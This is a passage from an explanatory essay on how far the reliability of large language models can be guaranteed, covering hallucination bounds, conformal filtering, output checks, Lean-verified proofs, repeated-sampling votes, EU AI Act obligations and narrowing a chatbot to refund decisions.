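The theorem also assumes that the model learns only from examples and has to answer. Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers can't hallucinate, and the theorem doesn't apply when a system gets further information about *f* from a database or another tool. Abstaining on hard questions is not enough, because a model that answers any unfamiliar question will be wrong for some choice of *f*. To be safe, the system should answer only when it has stored the answer or something else has checked it.

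Checking an answer can be easy even when finding one is hard. For example, no known method can quickly decide, for every list of numbers, whether some of them add up to a given total, and no such method exists if P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture. But if a model proposes a set of numbers from the list, a program can quickly check whether they add up to the total. A system that returns only sets that pass this check, and otherwise reports that it found no solution, never gives a wrong answer.

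Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models guess. They compare writing correct statements with the easier job of recognising them. Imagine a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and let err_c be the share that a classifier based on the model's own probabilities gets wrong. The model's error rate when it generates text, err, then satisfies

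err ≥ 2 × err_c − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is tiny.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many are missing from it. If that share is 20%, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Spelling does follow patterns, and the paper uses it as an example of something a classifier can learn accurately. This minimum error rate is therefore a much smaller obstacle to guaranteeing correct spelling than to guaranteeing correct birthdays.

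The result also depends on *δ* being small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large *δ* could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training need not keep it small, and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only the questions its database or calculator can handle and says "I don't know" to everything else.

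*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of this theory defined a fact as whatever the source of the training documents contains. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct proof of a new theorem.

Assistants keep guessing after post-training partly because of how people test them. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers simply right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, which beats zero. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering with 80% confidence scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average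 and abstaining is better. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

This scoring rewards a model for accurately predicting its own errors. Current agents often do this poorly, so their decisions to abstain can't support a guarantee without further tests.

### Filtering out doubtful claims

Conformal methods can turn even a poor confidence score into a guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto's *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applied them to LLM answers. Software splits each answer into claims, gives each one a confidence score, and deletes those below a cut-off. The guarantee comes from how the cut-off is chosen, which *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes.

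Suppose a company wants at least 90% of its answers to contain no false claims. It collects 99 answers and has people mark the false claims in each. For every answer, it records the highest confidence score of any false claim. It sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. From then on, the software deletes every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.

If the next question comes from the same source as the first 99, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 100. So there is at least a 90% chance that its most convincing false claim scores no higher than the cut-off, and if so, the software deletes all its false claims. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general success rate as between 1 − *α* and 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1), where *α* is the permitted failure rate and *n* is the number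 of marked answers. With *α* = 10% and *n* = 99, that is between 90% and 91%.

The guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are, but bad scores make the software delete many true claims along with false ones. An answer counts as a success even if every claim in it has been deleted. The 90% is an average over all questions, so a system could meet the target by being right on 97.5% of common questions and 60% of rare ones, if the rare ones make up a fifth of the total.

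The marked answers have to resemble the new ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4, then filtered answers from a different model, Qwen3-4B. The share of factual answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some scoring methods withstood the change, but they kept much less useful content.

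Deleting a claim can also leave a chain of reasoning with a missing step. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension that tracks which claims depend on which. The extension assumes that the correct dependencies are already known, but in practice they may not be.

A system can instead withhold a whole answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that some guarantees of this kind limit the chance that the system both answers and is wrong. If it answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong, that chance is only 5%, but a user who receives an answer has a 50% chance of being misled. The paper also notes that a right answer can take many equivalent forms, so developers often use a looser test of correctness, which incomplete or misleading answers may pass.

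### Checking the output instead of the model

Software can also guarantee some properties of an output without statistics. For example, it can block every token that would break the rules of a data format, so that the finished output always follows them. The output may still contain a wrong price in a correctly formatted field.

Software that applies a model's edits as patches can likewise guarantee that the rest of the file stays the same. If the software is correct, this guarantee holds for any document, prompt or model, including future models. A claim based on 3,000 test letters would need new tests whenever the documents, prompt or model changed.

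A similar check gives a limited guarantee even when the task is to make an email warmer. A program can reject any rewrite that omits a price, date or name from the original. It would still accept a friendly email that offers a $50 refund when the original refused one, because both emails mention $50.

Proof checkers offer the strongest guarantees because they can verify an entire mathematical argument. Lean is a language for writing proofs precisely enough for a program to check every step. In October 2026 it was used on a very surprising result in computer science, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

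The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination of values takes about 2^*n* steps. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm would still need exponentially many steps, about 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero.

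*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows like *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). That exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for any positive *c*, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps once *n* is large enough. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is therefore false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also formalised in Lean. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input, after generating 14 million tokens.

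A model could go wrong at any of those tokens, but nobody has to estimate how often it does, because Lean either accepts the finished proof or rejects it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check on an earlier result, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches what they meant. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the paper's main theorem. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

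Szeider also calculated that the version of the algorithm that attains the paper's main limit improves on trying every possibility only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. The proof fully guarantees what it states, but it doesn't give anyone a faster way to solve a real 3-SAT problem.

Formal statements also take work, even for facts that nobody doubts. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) goes through a classic proof about randomised algorithms. One step needs *n*^*k*/2^*n* to be less than 1, which is false for some short inputs (lengths 2 to 9 when *k* is 3), so Lean needs these handled separately. Another step relies on a computer being able to combine strings of bits quickly. The blog's earlier account of the proof left this out because it was so obvious, but it is very complicated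 to formalise. AI is now doing some of this work. The post gave one result as an example that had no Lean proof, but an update reports that OpenAI had released one.

### A million steps by vote

When no checker is available, a system can ask the model the same question repeatedly and choose among the answers by vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

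The system made a separate request for each move. It gave the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy that works for any even number of disks, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. It kept sampling answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other.

Suppose there are only two candidate answers, the model picks the right one with probability *p*, and its votes are independent. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image, with every vote reversed, that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The winning sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as its mirror image. Since this is true of every pair, the right answer wins with probability

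1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

When *p* is 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer:

| Required lead *k* | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that a million steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds only about one vote per step. The same arithmetic applies to an 800-word letter if the model decides separately whether to change each word. At 99.9% accuracy per word, requiring a lead of two raises the chance of a fully correct letter from 45% to 99.9%, if the errors are independent.

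Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got roughly one step in a thousand wrong, with *k* = 3. The system made every move correctly. By itself, this one successful trial of the whole task supports only the claim that the system succeeds at least 5% of the time. The argument for expecting another success relies mostly on the formula and the measured error rate, and therefore on the assumptions behind them.

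One assumption is that every step is about equally easy. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar system, treats errors as independent because each request uses a different random seed. But a new seed changes only which answer the software picks, not the model's probabilities, and for some prompts the most likely answer may be wrong. If one step in the million has *p* = 0.3, a lead of four gives only a 3% chance of the right answer on that step, so the whole task nearly always fails. A lead of eight lowers that chance to 0.1%, because more voting makes the model's most likely answer more certain to win.

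The Hanoi experiment had a mild form of this problem. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. There were many more such steps when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. One step took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding long or badly formatted answers, which were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. A system that corrects the format automatically would lose that warning.

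Using several agents doesn't necessarily help. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes how agents with correlated errors can agree on the same false answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes the Hanoi system's voting as random redundancy, as opposed to a check that follows a fixed logical rule. If such a rule can be written for a step, it can catch an error that every vote shares.

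Voting also needs answers that match. Two requests for the next Hanoi move can return exactly the same text, but two warmer versions of an email almost never will, so no version would get more votes than the others. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could decide which answers are equivalent, and they leave steps that require open-ended ideas to future work. For an email, that model would have to judge whether two rewrites are equally warm, which nobody had managed to specify. Even if it judged well, the vote would select the most typical rewrite, which is usually not what a user who wants a particular voice is asking for.

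## What limits does this set for testing, law and promises to users?

A tester can check a spellchecker against its word list, and a regulator can ask whether a surgical robot is safe for surgery, because both know what the product is for. It is harder to test or regulate an LLM, or to make promises to its buyers, because its makers don't know most of what people will ask it to do.

### Tests without a complete list

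Suppose a company tests a model on 50 kinds of request in 20 languages, with five wordings of each and five runs per wording. That takes 25,000 runs, yet it covers only one example of each kind of request in each language. It also gives no direct evidence about any other kind of request.

A success in those runs shows that the model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. Before researchers tried putting worked solutions in the prompt, a test of the largest GPT models on school word problems would have measured less than half of what the models could do.

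Developers and outside evaluators often give a model many attempts, better tools or extra training on a task before they conclude that it can't do the task. This makes a negative result more convincing, but someone may later find a method that works.

Makers of the most powerful models must also watch for problems after release. According to the European Commission, EU law requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", meaning risks that could significantly affect the EU market, to evaluate their models, report incidents and protect the models from attack. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought of, but only after the failures have happened.

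Some researchers doubt that any benchmark could measure general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general AI. It questions their construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people claim it measures. If a model scores 90% on a set of exams, anyone who calls that score a measure of general ability has to show that the exams represent everything else people might ask, and nobody has a complete list of those requests to compare the exams with.

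One reply is that a test can help predict performance on tasks it doesn't include. Zhou and colleagues' program, for example, predicted models' successes better than chance even on new benchmarks, though less well than on familiar ones. This justifies a claim such as "this model will probably do well on questions with these demands", which is much narrower than a claim of general ability.

### Who is responsible when a product has no fixed purpose

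The EU AI Act distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots and recruitment tools, from the models inside them. It regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's risk depends largely on its intended purpose, defined as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents show what that use is. A system counts as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in the Act, or if it is part of certain regulated products and affects their safety. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives the examples of software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides whether someone can get a loan.

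This works well for a program that only sorts job applications, but a general chatbot can sort applications, write poems and fix code. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, points out that the intended purpose and risk class of such systems can be harder to determine.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a whole system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose would then include those uses. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind the courts even in their final form. If the final version keeps this position, advertising a chatbot as useful for everything could bring it under the same rules as hiring software.

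The Act also covers companies that adapt someone else's system. Suppose a company takes a general chatbot that isn't classified as high-risk and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* makes that company the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that brings, because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose. The chatbot's original maker is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the company comply by handing over adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the company access for testing.

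This division of work is sensible because the original maker knows how it built the system and the new provider knows how people will use it. But the original maker can disclose only the failures it knows about. If it never tested the chatbot on job applications, the recruitment company has to find the failures there itself.

The original maker can also avoid this duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption and the draft guidelines each give makers of general systems a reason to exclude high-risk uses. A recruitment company that ignored the exclusion would still become the provider, but it could not rely on that duty to get the documents it needs.

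Article 25 also requires companies that supply a model or other component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, access and help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 25, when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

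| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points their providers to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the same presumption.

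Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also object to the delay, because a system already on sale when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A product built on an LLM may not stay exempt for long if replacing the model counts as such a change.

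The amendments also include a rule that doesn't depend on a system's intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited companies from supplying certain systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this, as well as any general image generator if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

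Here the law specifies a harmful output, so a provider knows what to test for even if it doesn't know what else people will do with the system. The same approach would be much harder to apply to bad advice or a mistranslated contract, because whether advice or a translation is wrong depends on the question, the source text and what the user needed.

### What a seller can promise

Companies that sell general models advertise a wide range of uses, but their terms of service generally disclaim any warranty that the output will be accurate. The two can be consistent, because a warranty of accuracy would cover whatever a customer types, including tasks the company has never seen. The company can't honestly state a failure rate for those tasks, since a benchmark score is an average over questions that someone chose.

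A provider could make narrower promises. For example, it could promise that output will follow a set data format, that it will keep a version of the model available for a year, or that the model will correct the spelling in a specified kind of letter at a stated success rate. Only the last is a promise about how well the model does a task, and it requires specification and testing that a general product lacks.

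A model maker's disclaimer to a business doesn't settle what that business owes its own customers. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger. One tribunal's decision on a small claim doesn't bind courts elsewhere, so the Princeton researchers go too far when they say the case established that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs. But the case does show that a business may have to compensate a customer for a model's wrong answer even though its supplier never promised a right one.

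Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service may also fail to protect the maker of a general system from the high-risk rules. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the exclusion is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. A company that forbids hiring decisions in its terms would still be subject to the rules if it published a video of a recruiter using its chatbot to rank applicants. It would have to describe the limits consistently wherever it describes the product.

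### Narrowing a general model to one task

A business that deploys a model can avoid many of these problems by using it for fewer tasks. For example, an online shop that receives 1,000 customer emails a day, 600 of them refund requests, could use the model to answer only the refund requests and leave the other 400 emails to staff.

Instructing a model to handle only refunds may not keep it to that task. The model in AI Dungeon would discuss other subjects even after extra training for fantasy role-play. The shop can enforce the limit with ordinary software that accepts only three outputs from the model (approve, refuse or pass to staff) and sends the customer a standard reply. The model then can't invent a policy or make promises to customers, though it can still approve the wrong refund.

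The shop also needs a refund policy precise enough to settle each case. "Accept returns of unused goods within 30 days" doesn't specify whether shoes that a customer has tried on count as used, or whether the 30 days start with the order or the delivery. Staff may have been deciding such cases inconsistently for years. The shop has to either settle them or tell the model to pass them on.

Next, the shop can have staff mark the right decisions for its past emails, then test the model on them. The Princeton researchers recommend repeating the tests, rewording the requests and recording rule violations, as they did in their tests of agents. They cite New York City's official chatbot as an example of inconsistency because it gave different, incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question.

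Extra runs don't make up for a small sample of emails, however. If the shop tests each of 200 emails five times and all the runs succeed, it has 1,000 successes but still only 200 emails. That supports a failure rate below about 1.5% for this kind of email, not the 0.3% that 1,000 different emails would support.

How good the test results must be depends on the consequences of a mistake. Researchers at Princeton University suggest stricter thresholds for a chatbot that handles money than for an internal research assistant. They also recommend repeating the tests regularly, because suppliers often update their models. If staff take five minutes to mark each email, a test set of 200 takes about 17 hours. The shop can reuse the marked emails after an update, but it will need new ones when its policy or its customers' requests change.

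Finally, someone has to decide whether a person checks the model's decisions. The Princeton researchers distinguish *augmentation*, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from *automation*, where nobody does. They note that an agent failing unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. The shop could use both, with staff approving refunds above $100 and the software paying smaller ones automatically. Delaying each automatic payment by a day would give staff a chance to cancel mistakes, since stopping a refund is much easier than getting the money back.

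The largest cost may be the work the model no longer does. Suppose it gets 1% of refund decisions wrong and 10% of the other emails, and staff take five minutes to answer an email and make no mistakes:

| | Model answers everything | Model handles only refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Emails handled by the model | 1,000 | 600 |
| Wrong answers per day | 46 | 6 |
| Staff time per day | None | 33 hours |

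Narrowing the task prevents 40 mistakes a day but takes 2,000 minutes of staff time, or 50 minutes per mistake prevented. That time is well spent if a typical mistake means a lost customer or a legal claim, but if it means only a short apology and a corrected reply, the shop would do better to let the model answer everything. These figures leave out the refund requests that the model passes to staff, which would add to the staff time.

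Narrowing a chatbot to a specific use can also bring new legal duties. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses include hiring decisions but not an online shop's refund decisions. If the shop adapted its refund chatbot to rank job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system once the rules for such systems apply in December 2027.

The shop can later give the model more of the remaining emails, one kind at a time. Delivery questions might be next, because software can check the answers against the courier's records. Complaints about rude staff would be much harder to add, since the shop would first have to decide what counts as a good reply.
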